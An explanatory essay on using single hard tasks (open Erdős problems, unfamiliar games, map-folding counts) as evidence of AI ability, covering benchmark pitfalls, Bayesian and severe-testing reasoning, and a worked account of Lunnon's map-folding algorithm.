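# Hard single tasks as tests of AI: map folding, open problems and unfamiliar games

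## What a single hard task is meant to show

A capability demonstration is a single task that someone names as evidence about AI. If a system completes the task, that person will accept that the system has some ability. The task is usually hard to do but easy to state, and ideally easy to check. Examples include finding a fast method for counting the ways to fold a map, proving a famous conjecture, and winning a game that nobody has played before. People have been collecting such tasks for a long time. In *Concrete AI tasks bleg*, Grace (2016) asked readers for things that AI could not yet do.

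These tasks tend to come out of disagreements. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress, signed a bet on 30 December 2024. They disagree about where the technology is going, but in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* they agreed on what success would look like. One item on their list is for an AI to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and then solve original puzzles in the game's world.

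The game is one of ten tasks, and Brundage wins the bet if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Both men accept that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with the breadth of human ability. Much of the rest of the text sets conditions. A panel of judges decides. The films and novels must be new to the system, which may not read the reviews. Nobody may build a system entirely for one task, and each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Without such conditions, the two sides could agree on the task and still disagree about whether a system had done it.

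### One success and a rate of success

A benchmark scores every system in the same way on a fixed set of tasks, and gives the fraction each system solved under those conditions. A demonstration gives what *About FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, calls an existence proof. Mathematicians can prove that a kind of object exists by producing one example, however rare such objects are. Similarly, one good case refutes the claim that no AI system can do a task at all. People still took that claim seriously in early 2025, when Abram Demski was asking for even one confirmed example of a novel insight from a language model and Cole Wyeth predicted that there would be none.

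A single case leaves a great deal open, though. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes the claim about AI capability as a template with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. A demonstration fills in the task but often leaves the expense and the supervision blank. It cannot fill in the success rate, which depends on how many problems or attempts the reported successes came from. Tao had complained in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

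In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured how often AI models could settle open problems in one small part of mathematics. Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, and he picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four models settled none.

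The same project also shows that a result can be impressive as a demonstration without counting toward a benchmark score. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture dating from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it perhaps his first serious problem. As a demonstration, this is probably the most striking result in the paper, but it is not included in the 3% because the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom report it separately, among further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, which brought the model's total to five conjectures for more than $220,000 of computing.

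In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had kept unpublished. Expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this 70% combines the results of all four systems, and that no single system achieved it. The result is closer to seven demonstrations that some AI system could solve a particular problem than to a success rate.

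Neither kind of evidence measures the pace of discovery in the world at large. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes it as settled that language models can make novel discoveries and looks for changes in the historical rates of discovery. As of August 2026, the acceleration was sharp for software vulnerabilities and milder for mathematical results, with no dramatic change for optimisations. The mathematical finding soon became dated. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once, and by the end of that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems between them had solved 17 of the 68 problems.

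### The systems and the vocabulary

Most of these systems are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing. This training gives the model wide knowledge of what people have already written, and most arguments about what its answers prove stem from that knowledge.

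Developers then train the model further by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can do much of the scoring. Models trained this way often write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits this kind of reasoning, first seen in OpenAI's o1 and o3, with the first real progress on its oldest puzzles. Models trained on text alone still did poorly on those puzzles in March 2026.

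An agent is a model that acts in a loop: it takes a step, sees what happened and chooses the next step. Its scaffold, which some researchers call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In the Erdős benchmark, the scaffold included a command line, a text editor, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Elicitation is the broader term for the prompts, tools, time and money used to get a model's best performance. It can change a result greatly, so a low score may badly understate what a model can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when the model carried forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

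A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new text went into its training data. The date matters because the training data may contain a test's questions or answers, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may pass by recall, which means producing an answer, or its main idea, from material it saw in training or found by search. Recall comes in degrees. A model may reproduce a published solution or, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, recombine known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research, and experts may struggle to tell where a given solution falls between the two. Recall is the most common example of a shortcut, which is any way of passing a test without the ability the test was supposed to show. Another example is exploiting a bug in the checking program.

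A verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. It can be very simple. To check a claimed whole-number solution to an equation, it substitutes the numbers and compares the two sides, which works even if nobody knew a solution beforehand. Most mathematical results are arguments rather than objects, however, and these can be written in Lean, a language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. In the Erdős benchmark, a model had to submit a Lean proof that the conjecture was true or that it was false.

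### Three families of task

The first example is map folding. If a map's creases divide it into a grid of labelled panels, its folding count is the number of distinct stacks you can make by folding it along the creases. A two-by-two map has a count of 8 and a three-by-three map has 1,368, according to Sloane's table in *Number of ways of folding an n X n sheet of stamps*. The challenge is to write a program that computes the exact count for much larger maps in reasonable time. ThatsMaths' *Folding Maps* (2019) describes the problem as remarkably easy to state, with a solution that remains elusive. A really fast method may not exist. Even for a single strip of stamps, *My Favorite Integer Sequences* could report neither an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the strip's length nor a proof that there is none.

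An open problem is a question that nobody has published an answer to when the test begins. In February 2026, Epoch AI added to its collection the problem of producing a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. A laptop can check a candidate in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to search. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model, Claude.

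An unfamiliar game is one whose rules or content the system has not met in training, so it has to find out for itself what the problem is. The games of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March, come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys or clicks to try, and must work out what the moves do and what counts as winning. At the launch, people could finish every game and the best AI systems scored 0.26%. The 99.9% score described above came later that year.

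### What people want the task to prove

People tend to use these tests to assess four different claims, and a task relevant to one may be irrelevant to another.

The most modest claim is that the system reasons, meaning that it reaches an answer through steps it did not have ready-made. A correct solution to a problem with no published answer is decent evidence for this, even if the solution uses only known ideas. One of the problems set by Abouzaid and colleagues closely resembled one that its contributor had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by translating the published proof into the new setting. That takes some reasoning but hardly shows a new idea, and some of the solutions borrowed phrasing from the earlier paper line by line without citing it.

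Having new ideas is a stronger claim and much harder to judge. In the same batch, one system solved a problem about random processes by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. But differing from one human proof doesn't show much novelty, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. Difficulty doesn't reliably indicate novelty either, since a famous problem can be solved by a small change to an old method that everybody had missed. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) distinguishes computation from concepts and suggests that the convincing case would be an idea that, once explained in words, lets other people understand something and build on it. The commentary also predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about which results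 are "novel" and "useful", and a verifier can't help with that because it checks only correctness.

A system learns quickly if it needs little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation measures this by counting the moves a player makes the first time it plays a game, so blind trial and error lowers the score. A proof of an open problem provides almost no evidence of how quickly a model learns, because the proof would be just as valid if the model had already learned most of the relevant literature and then worked for sixteen hours.

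A hard task may also be meant to show that AI can do research, but proving things is only part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues test proofs because, they say, they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures solving problems but not finding them, and that finding them is the harder part in much of mathematics. Tao adds that other mathematicians must then understand a result, accept it and work it into the theory of the field.

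GPT-6 Astra's results show how much these claims can differ in practice. With the more generous scaffold, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. A pre-release version of the same model settled 3% of the Erdős conjectures within budget. Nobody could have worked out either figure from the other. Specialists had failed to settle those conjectures for decades, so the 3% figure doesn't mean the model is good at games but bad at mathematics.

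### The working parts of a test

Any test of this kind has five parts: the inference that a system that completes the task has the ability, the task itself, a way of checking the answer, a safeguard against the system recalling the answer, and an account of the effort and human help behind the result. A fault in any one can spoil the test, even if the other four are sound.

When people use a single hard task to test AI, they most often leave unstated what they infer from the result. ARC Prize did state it. It said at launch that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it maintained this after a system achieved one, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

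Epoch AI's log of changes to its open problems illustrates the other parts. In July 2026 it dropped two problems because their verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution, and another because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Even a perfect verifier would not have fixed that last fault, which was in the task itself. To guard against recall, Epoch AI also retires each problem once somebody solves it, since a later model's solution would no longer be a discovery.

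Epoch AI has had the most trouble deciding how to credit solutions that involved human help. On 11 August 2026 it credited humans with solving a long-standing algebra problem about a structure called the Mathieu group M23. AI had taken part, but Epoch AI credited humans because one author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. The provisional credit to AI for the Hadamard matrix followed a day later. In September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people had solved by directing an AI system step by step and would probably not have solved without it.

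## What a pass or a failure should change in your beliefs

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

A pass is good evidence of an ability only if a system without the ability would probably have failed. This idea owes a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to know what separated Einstein's physics from theories such as psychoanalysis. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child. Popper then imagined a man who drowns a child on purpose and another who gives his life trying to save one. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits either act, neither is evidence for it.

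Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in 1919, that would have refuted the theory. Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it, and he held that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction of this kind.

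Both sides of an argument about AI can end up in Adler's position. Someone who attributes every success to memorised text and every failure to a lack of understanding will never see a result that counts against their view. Neither will someone who blames every failure on a bad prompt. Memorised text and bad prompts do explain some results, but someone who would give the same explanation whatever happened hasn't tested their view.

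In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. One of her examples of a test that wasn't severe comes from a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, for which more than 100 patients signed up. The trials relied on a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. According to a student who raised the alarm, its developers had checked the model only on the samples that fitted it best and had thrown out more than half of the data. Two researchers at another cancer centre repeated the check, keeping the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it, and found that the predictions were no better than chance.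 Passing the original check was very little evidence that the model worked, because a bad model would have passed too.

### Putting numbers on a pass and a failure

Severity depends on how often a system without the ability would pass anyway. To work out what you should believe after a result, you need two more numbers: how often a system with the ability would pass, and how likely you thought the ability was beforehand (the "prior"). Bayes' rule combines the three:

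P(ability, given a pass) = P(pass, given ability) × P(ability) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has some ability, and you expect it to pass the test 60% of the time if it has the ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the ability and 120 of those would pass, along with 40 of the 800 without it. A pass should therefore raise your estimate from 20% to 75%, because systems with the ability account for 120 of the 160 passes. A failure should lower it to about 9.5%, because they account for 80 of the 840 failures.

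If shortcuts such as a leaked answer or a faulty checker raise the pass rate of systems without the ability from 5% to 40%, then 320 of them pass instead of 40. A pass now raises your estimate that a system has the ability to only about 27%. The system's output may look exactly the same in both cases, and the estimate is lower only because a system without the ability could more easily have passed.

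An unusual method isn't necessarily a shortcut, though. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn against dismissing a success merely because the model reached it in a way a person wouldn't. In their example, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't really add, because it will fail on a sum that isn't in the table.

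The same calculation shows how a task's difficulty affects what you can learn from it. All four rows below start from the 20% prior.

| Test | Passes with the ability | Passes without it | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
| The same test with shortcuts | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| A test that able systems rarely fail | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1.3% |
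| A very hard task | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |

The last row roughly describes a famous open problem. A pass is very strong evidence, but a failure moves the estimate by less than a percentage point, because almost everyone fails, including the best mathematicians. To learn from failures as well, a tester needs a task that a system with the ability would nearly always complete.

People who disagree about AI will usually start from different priors, so they can agree about the test and still disagree about the system after a pass. In the first example, a system with the ability is 12 times as likely to pass as one without, so a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 12. A sceptic who starts at 2% moves to about 20%, while an enthusiast who starts at 60% moves to about 95%. A second pass, on a separate task with the same pass rates, would take the sceptic to about 75%.

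Popper and Mayo would both object to some of this, because neither thinks science is about assigning probabilities to claims. Mayo distinguishes a claim that is probable from one that has been well tested. In her terms, the pass in the first example has a severity of 95%, because a system without the ability would have failed 95% of the time. The shortcuts reduce that to 60%. Neither figure depends on the prior. Popper's approach has more arithmetic in common with Bayes' rule. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (Rubin, 2025) gives a formula he proposed for severity, which divides the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability on background knowledge alone. In the first example, a pass has a probability of 60% if the system has the ability and 16% on background knowledge alone, so the result is 3.75. Bayes' rule multiplies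 the prior of 20% by the same number to get 75%.

### Why a failure is ambiguous

A prediction that a system will pass a task assumes that it has the ability, that the prompt is fair, that the system has enough time, that the checker works, and that the task can be done at all. If the system fails, at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which, so the system may still have the ability.

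In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this problem with Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault measured the speeds and found that light was slower in water. Duhem thought this refuted Newton's system as a whole but not necessarily the projectiles, because the fault might have been in another assumption, such as how the projectiles interact with water. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to find the fault as a watchmaker can with a watch. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, although their arguments differed considerably.

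These extra assumptions are one reason a system with the ability had only a 60% chance of passing in the example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the prompt is fair, a 90% chance that the time is sufficient, a 95% chance that the checker works and an 80% chance that the task is solvable. If these are independent, all four hold only about 62% of the time, so even a system that never made a mistake of its own would fail more than a third of such tests.

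Each assumption can go wrong in practice. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) describes a "task demand" as a feature of a task that creates challenges unrelated to the ability being measured. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it simply because it is allowed to write a longer chain of reasoning.

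Faulty checkers have affected results on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports, and it uses hidden tests to check whether a model's fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

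OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests reject correct work, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best score had reached 80.3%, which is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones.

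In principle, Bayes' rule can divide the blame for a failure among the assumptions. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of the same book, Mayo objects that people can adjust their probabilities to put the blame wherever they like. She prefers to test the assumptions separately. For example, a sore throat has many possible causes, but a doctor can still test for strep quite reliably.

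AI testers can often do the same. They can give the checker an answer they know is right, give a human expert the exact instructions the system received, or raise the time limit and see whether anything changes. If a system with the ability would have a 95% chance of passing after these checks, a failure lowers the estimate to 1.3% instead of 9.5%. But nobody can check in advance that an open problem is solvable. If there is no really fast way to count map foldings, even the most able system will fail to find one.

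### One success out of many attempts

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of completing each of 100 independent tasks. Its chance of failing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so its chance of at least one success is about 63%. If its developer announces the success and doesn't mention the other 99 attempts, a reader may think the system is good at such tasks, when it fails 99 times in 100. If the tasks resemble each other, so that the system tends to pass or fail them together, the chance of at least one success is lower than 63%. It falls to 1% if the system always passes either all of them or none.

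Suppose somebody tries 20 tasks, each with the pass rates of the first example, and reports only that the system passed one. A system without the ability would pass at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time, and a system with it would almost certainly do so. The report should raise your estimate from 20% to only 28%, rather than to 75%. If you then learned that the system had failed the other 19, you should conclude that it almost certainly lacks the ability, because a system with it would have passed about 12. Companies' announcements of a success are hard to interpret without the number of problems their models tried, because the number of failures can determine whether the overall result is evidence for or against an ability.

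R. A. Fisher, who founded modern significance testing, similarly asked for "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure" (quoted by Mayo). He meant that researchers should know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to show the effect. In a test of AI, that would mean running the same system on more tasks of the same kind and reporting every result.

A large number of attempts doesn't always weaken the evidence. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo gives the example of searching a database for a match with a criminal's DNA. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a million comparisons have only about a 0.1% chance of producing one, so a match is still strong evidence. Similarly, if a system tries a million grids and a good verifier confirms that the last one is a Hadamard matrix, the earlier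 failures don't weaken that result. They do matter if someone claims that the system had an insight, because a lucky blind search would have produced the same grid.

### Fixing the criteria beforehand

Someone who decides what counts as success after seeing the results is also making many attempts, though this is harder to notice. Suppose they would have found any of ten criteria convincing, and a system without the ability has an independent 5% chance of meeting each. It will meet at least one about 40% of the time. If they then present that one as the test, a pass should raise an observer's credence that the system has the ability from 20% to only about 38%. This can happen without any dishonesty, when someone looks at the results and is impressed by the best one.

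A sceptic can likewise explain away passes. If they can always find a reason not to count one, their claim that the system lacks the ability would survive even if it were false, so its survival is no evidence for it. Popper accused Marx's followers of protecting the Marxist theory of history in this way. He says some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out to be wrong, but the followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

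Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's predictions and analysis before seeing the data. Lakens (2019), a psychologist who writes about research methods, argues that its purpose is to convince other people that the test was what the researcher says it was. Researchers who only wanted to avoid fooling themselves could make a mental note of the criterion. A written record matters even more in a dispute about AI, where each side suspects the other of changing the criterion after seeing the result. For a single hard task, a useful record would state the claim, the task, the checker, the budget and the human help allowed. It would also state what each side will conclude from a failure, which people are more likely to forget.

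The likelihood principle provides a respectable argument that it shouldn't matter when someone first thought of a hypothesis. According to this principle, which some statisticians accept, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Mayo rejects the principle because it takes no account of how often a procedure misleads the people who use it. But she agrees that a hypothesis formed after seeing the data can pass a severe test. When someone dented her 1976 Camaro, she worked out what kind of car had done it by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She had used the dent to form the hypothesis, but it was practically impossible for anything else to have left that shape.

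If a system produces a correct proof of a famous conjecture, it hardly matters whether anyone had named that conjecture as a test beforehand, because such a proof is almost impossible to get by luck. Setting criteria in advance matters most when success is a matter of degree or judgement, such as whether a novel is good or an idea is new. For single AI tasks, I think the dispute about likelihood also matters less than it seems, because a Bayesian who knows that only successes get reported has to include that fact in the evidence. The 28% estimate for one reported success in 20 attempts came from Bayes' rule.

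### Objections to naming the task in advance

One objection is that developers can train for a criterion that is fixed in public. They may train a model on hundreds of similar tasks, or the test material may leak into its training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks came from public code, is a severe case. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specific wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from the information given. Passing a task like that is better evidence of a leak than of skill. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not, and the model's written reasoning included details about that parameter from the software's release notes.

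A tester can fix a criterion without publishing the exact task, which the objection is right to warn against. Rubin describes preregistration as a time-stamped document that researchers release along with their final report. Similarly, a tester can announce the kind of task and the standard for success, but keep the particular task secret until the day of the test. Marcus and Brundage did something similar when they specified almost any new video game instead of naming one. Developers can still train on video games in general, but if that makes a model good at games it has never seen, the model has acquired the ability the test was meant to measure. The drawbacks are that outsiders have to trust the tester until the task is revealed, and the tester can use each secret task only once.

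Open problems need less protection because there is no known answer to leak. A developer might still build a system that works on only one conjecture. Its proof would be just as valid, but would be evidence of a much narrower ability.

The other objection is that a person may learn something after the test that justifies changing the criterion. They may have thought a task needed insight, and then discover that a short program can do it or that the solution follows from a forgotten paper. It would be silly to keep treating the pass as proof of insight just because they had promised to.

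That is true. In the Bayes example, the person has learned that the chance of passing without the ability was nearer 40% than 5%, so they should settle on about 27% instead of 75%. But that is still above the original 20%, so even a good excuse doesn't entitle them to ignore the pass. They also need evidence for the excuse other than the AI system's pass. "It must have been easy, because a machine did it" is the same reasoning that made Adler's theory irrefutable. A short program that solves the task would be such evidence, and anyone could run it. Testers can also write down in advance any weaknesses they foresee, as Epoch AI does with caveats for its open problems.

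It helps to check both passes and failures for explanations other than the model's ability. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that its model had trouble with, and an audit of failures alone can only make a model look better. The company's conclusion is more credible because it also investigated the passes and found that memorised answers had inflated them.

Rubin's harder objection to flexible plans is that, although each departure from a plan may be reasonable, a procedure that permits such departures will mislead people at an unknown rate, so the plan no longer makes it easier to judge how severe the test was. The same objection applies to people who have revised their criteria for AI, sometimes for good reasons. The best answer is probably to keep the original verdict on the record, give the revised one next to it with the reason, and apply the new criterion only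 to the next system. Then anyone who thinks the reason is bad can go back to the original verdict.

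## The map-folding problem and how foldings are counted

In the map-folding problem, you fold a rectangular grid of equal, numbered panels along every crease, and nowhere else, until all the panels lie in a stack one panel wide. Two foldings count as different only if the panels are in a different order from top to bottom. Weisstein, in *Map Folding*, uses the same definition and notes that nobody knows a general formula for the number of foldings.

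Mathematicians treat the paper as having no thickness and look only at the finished stack. The order of the folds doesn't matter, nor does whether you could make them by hand. Even a six-panel map has some awkward stacks. In *Map Folding*, Dickau draws several that you can make only by tucking corners into an open pocket.

People studied strips of stamps long before they studied maps. *Foldings and Meanders* (Legendre, 2012) reports that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas asked in 1891 how many ways a strip of stamps can be folded, and that he credited the question to Émile Lemoine. By the 1930s the known counts went up to ten stamps. A strip is a map with only one row, and it is the easiest case for seeing why some orders are impossible.

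### Why some orders are impossible

Four panels can be put in 24 orders, but a strip of four can be folded into only 16 of them. One of the impossible orders is 1423. Each fold turns the next panel over, so the creases fall on alternate sides of the stack. If the crease between panels 1 and 2 is on the right, the crease between 2 and 3 is on the left, and the crease between 3 and 4 is on the right. In the order 1423, the 1–2 crease joins the first and third layers, and the 3–4 crease joins the second and fourth. Both are on the right, so one would have to pass through the other.

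Two creases on the same side of a stack cross only if their ends alternate. Otherwise, one lies entirely inside the other, as in 1342, or they lie one above the other, as in 1234. In a strip of four, 1–2 and 3–4 are the only creases that share a side, so an order is impossible exactly when panels from those two pairs alternate. Either pair can come first, and the panels within each pair can be in either order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 impossible orders and leaves 16 of the 24 orders. *Recursive and iterative approaches to generate rotation Gray codes for stamp foldings* (Liu, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lists all 16. A strip of three has no two creases on the same side, so all six orders work.

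For a longer strip, you compare every pair of creases on the same side. Legendre credits this rule to John Koehler, who published it in 1968. He also shows that the share of orders that pass falls towards zero as the strip gets longer. With ten panels, 14,060 of about 3.6 million orders pass, which is less than 0.4%.

A folded map with several rows has creases on all four sides of the stack. Successive creases between columns alternate between the right and left sides, and successive creases between rows alternate between the other two. Fofonov (2026), in *Exact Labelled Layer-Order Classification for Period-2 Mountain-Valley Assignments*, states that any two creases on the same side of a folded map must be nested or separate. Eppstein (2024), in *Computational Complexities of Folding*, proves that tests of this kind are sufficient, so any order that passes them describes a folded sheet that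 does not cut through itself. Checking one proposed stack is therefore quick. An eight-by-eight map has 112 crease segments between neighbouring panels, and only 1,544 pairs of them share a side.

The smallest example is a two-by-two map with panels 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Creases 1–2 and 3–4 share a side, and so do creases 1–3 and 2–4. In any stack of four, exactly one panel is two places away from panel 1. If it is panel 2, then 1–2 and 3–4 cross. If it is panel 3, then 1–3 and 2–4 cross. The stack is possible only if it is panel 4, which is diagonally opposite panel 1 on the map. Each of these cases covers a third of the 24 orders, so there are eight foldings:

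1243, 1342, 2134, 2431, 3124, 3421, 4213 and 4312.

### Lunnon's algorithm

You could in principle count foldings by testing every order, but a seven-by-seven map has about 6 × 10^62 orders. In 1968 Lunnon, in *A Map-Folding Problem*, described a much better method for strips, which builds up the possible stacks one panel at a time. He extended it to maps in 1971. For a map whose panels are numbered row by row, it works like this:

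1. Start with panel 1 alone, and keep it on top throughout.
2. Take the next panel in numerical order, and find the neighbours it already has in the stack. These are the panels to its left and directly above it on the map, if there are any.
3. For each of these neighbours, find the gaps where the new panel could go without making their shared crease cross another crease on the same side.
4. Put the panel into a gap that all of these neighbours allow, and return to step 2.
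5. When the last panel is in, add one to the count. Then take that panel out and try its next gap. When it has no gaps left, take out the panel before it and move that one instead.

Step 5 is called backtracking. It ensures that the program tries every possible series of choices exactly once.

Lunnon gives the example of a strip of five panels stacked in the order 13452. Panel 6 has to join panel 5, and there are five gaps below panel 1. The new crease is on the same side as crease 1–2, which runs from the top of the stack to the bottom, so panel 6 can't go underneath panel 2. It can't go between panels 3 and 4 either, because crease 3–4 closes off that gap, so three gaps are left. Instead of testing each gap separately, the program moves along the stack from panel 5 and jumps to the other end of any crease it meets on that side.

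A map with panels 1, 2, 3 in its top row and 4, 5, 6 in its bottom row shows what changes in two dimensions. Panel 2 must go below panel 1, and panel 3 can then go above or below panel 2, so there are two possible stacks of three. Panel 4 is joined only to panel 1 so far, and no other crease is on that side of the stack. It can therefore go in any of the three positions below panel 1 in each stack, which makes six possible stacks of four.

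Panel 5 has to join both panel 2 and panel 4. Together with panel 1, these form a two-by-two map, so panel 5 must go somewhere between panels 2 and 4. Four of the six stacks have one gap there. The other two have panel 3 between panels 2 and 4, which leaves two gaps, so there are eight possible stacks of five panels.

Panel 6 joins panels 3 and 5. In the stack 14523, the crease to panel 5 rules out the gap between 2 and 3, and the crease to panel 3 rules out the gaps between 1 and 4 and between 5 and 2. That leaves two of the five gaps for panel 6. The stack 13254 also allows two, and the other six stacks allow one each. This gives ten complete stacks with panel 1 on top, as Dickau also found, and multiplying by the six panels gives the full count of 60.

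### Why you can multiply by the number of panels

Moving the top panel of a valid stack to the bottom gives another valid stack. If the order is written around a circle, two creases cross when their ends alternate. The move changes only where you start reading the circle, so it can turn two nested creases into two separate ones but can't make them cross. Lunnon called this move "rotation" and described it as dragging a panel "supernaturally" through the others.

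Rotating a stack of n panels n times brings it back to where it started, and each panel is on top exactly once along the way. The foldings therefore fall into groups of n, each containing exactly one folding with panel 1 on top, so the total is n times the number of foldings with panel 1 on top. For the two-by-two map, those foldings are 1243 and 1342, so the total is 4 × 2 = 8.

Turning the part of the stack below panel 1 upside down gives another valid stack. This pairs 1243 with 1342, for example. For any map with more than two panels, the program needs to find only one stack from each pair, which halves the work again, and the full count must be divisible by twice the number of panels. Divisibility is a useful check on a program, though a wrong answer can pass it too.

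### The known counts and the next one

The known counts for square maps are in Sloane's table, which is part of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Map | Panels | Folding count | Multiple of the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 1,368 | 171 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 300,608 | 220 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 186,086,600 | 619 |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 123,912,532,224 | 666 |
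| 7 × 7 | 49 | 129,950,723,279,272 | 1,049 |

Sean Irvine added the last two counts in January 2018, and the table still stopped there in November 2025. There has been more progress on maps with two rows. Hunter Hogan computed the counts for 19 and 20 columns in March 2025, which gave OEIS's *Number of ways of folding a 2 X n strip of stamps* two new terms. The larger is 149,302,889,205,120. On PyPI's *mapFolding* page, where he publishes his software, Hogan says he is not a mathematician and has no training as a programmer.

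The multiples in the table rise unevenly, with only small increases at the even sizes, from 171 to 220 and from 619 to 666. The multiple for an eight-by-eight map is therefore probably not far above 1,049. If it is between 1,100 and 1,500, which is a rough guess from six multiples, the map has between 1.4 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^17 foldings.

Lunnon's method goes through the foldings one by one, so its running time is proportional to their number. A programmer whose notes appear on Ecosyste.ms' *map_folding* page ran a version of it on a 12-core computer. The six-by-six count took about two minutes, and the seven-by-seven count took about 42 hours, roughly 1,260 times as long. At that rate, the eight-by-eight count would take the same machine roughly five to nine years.

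A thousand such machines could finish in a few days if they shared the work evenly, so the eight-by-eight count is within reach of anyone willing to pay for it. The nine-by-nine count would probably take at least another thousand times as much work, or more than five years on the same machines. Each further increase in size would multiply the work by a similar factor or more.

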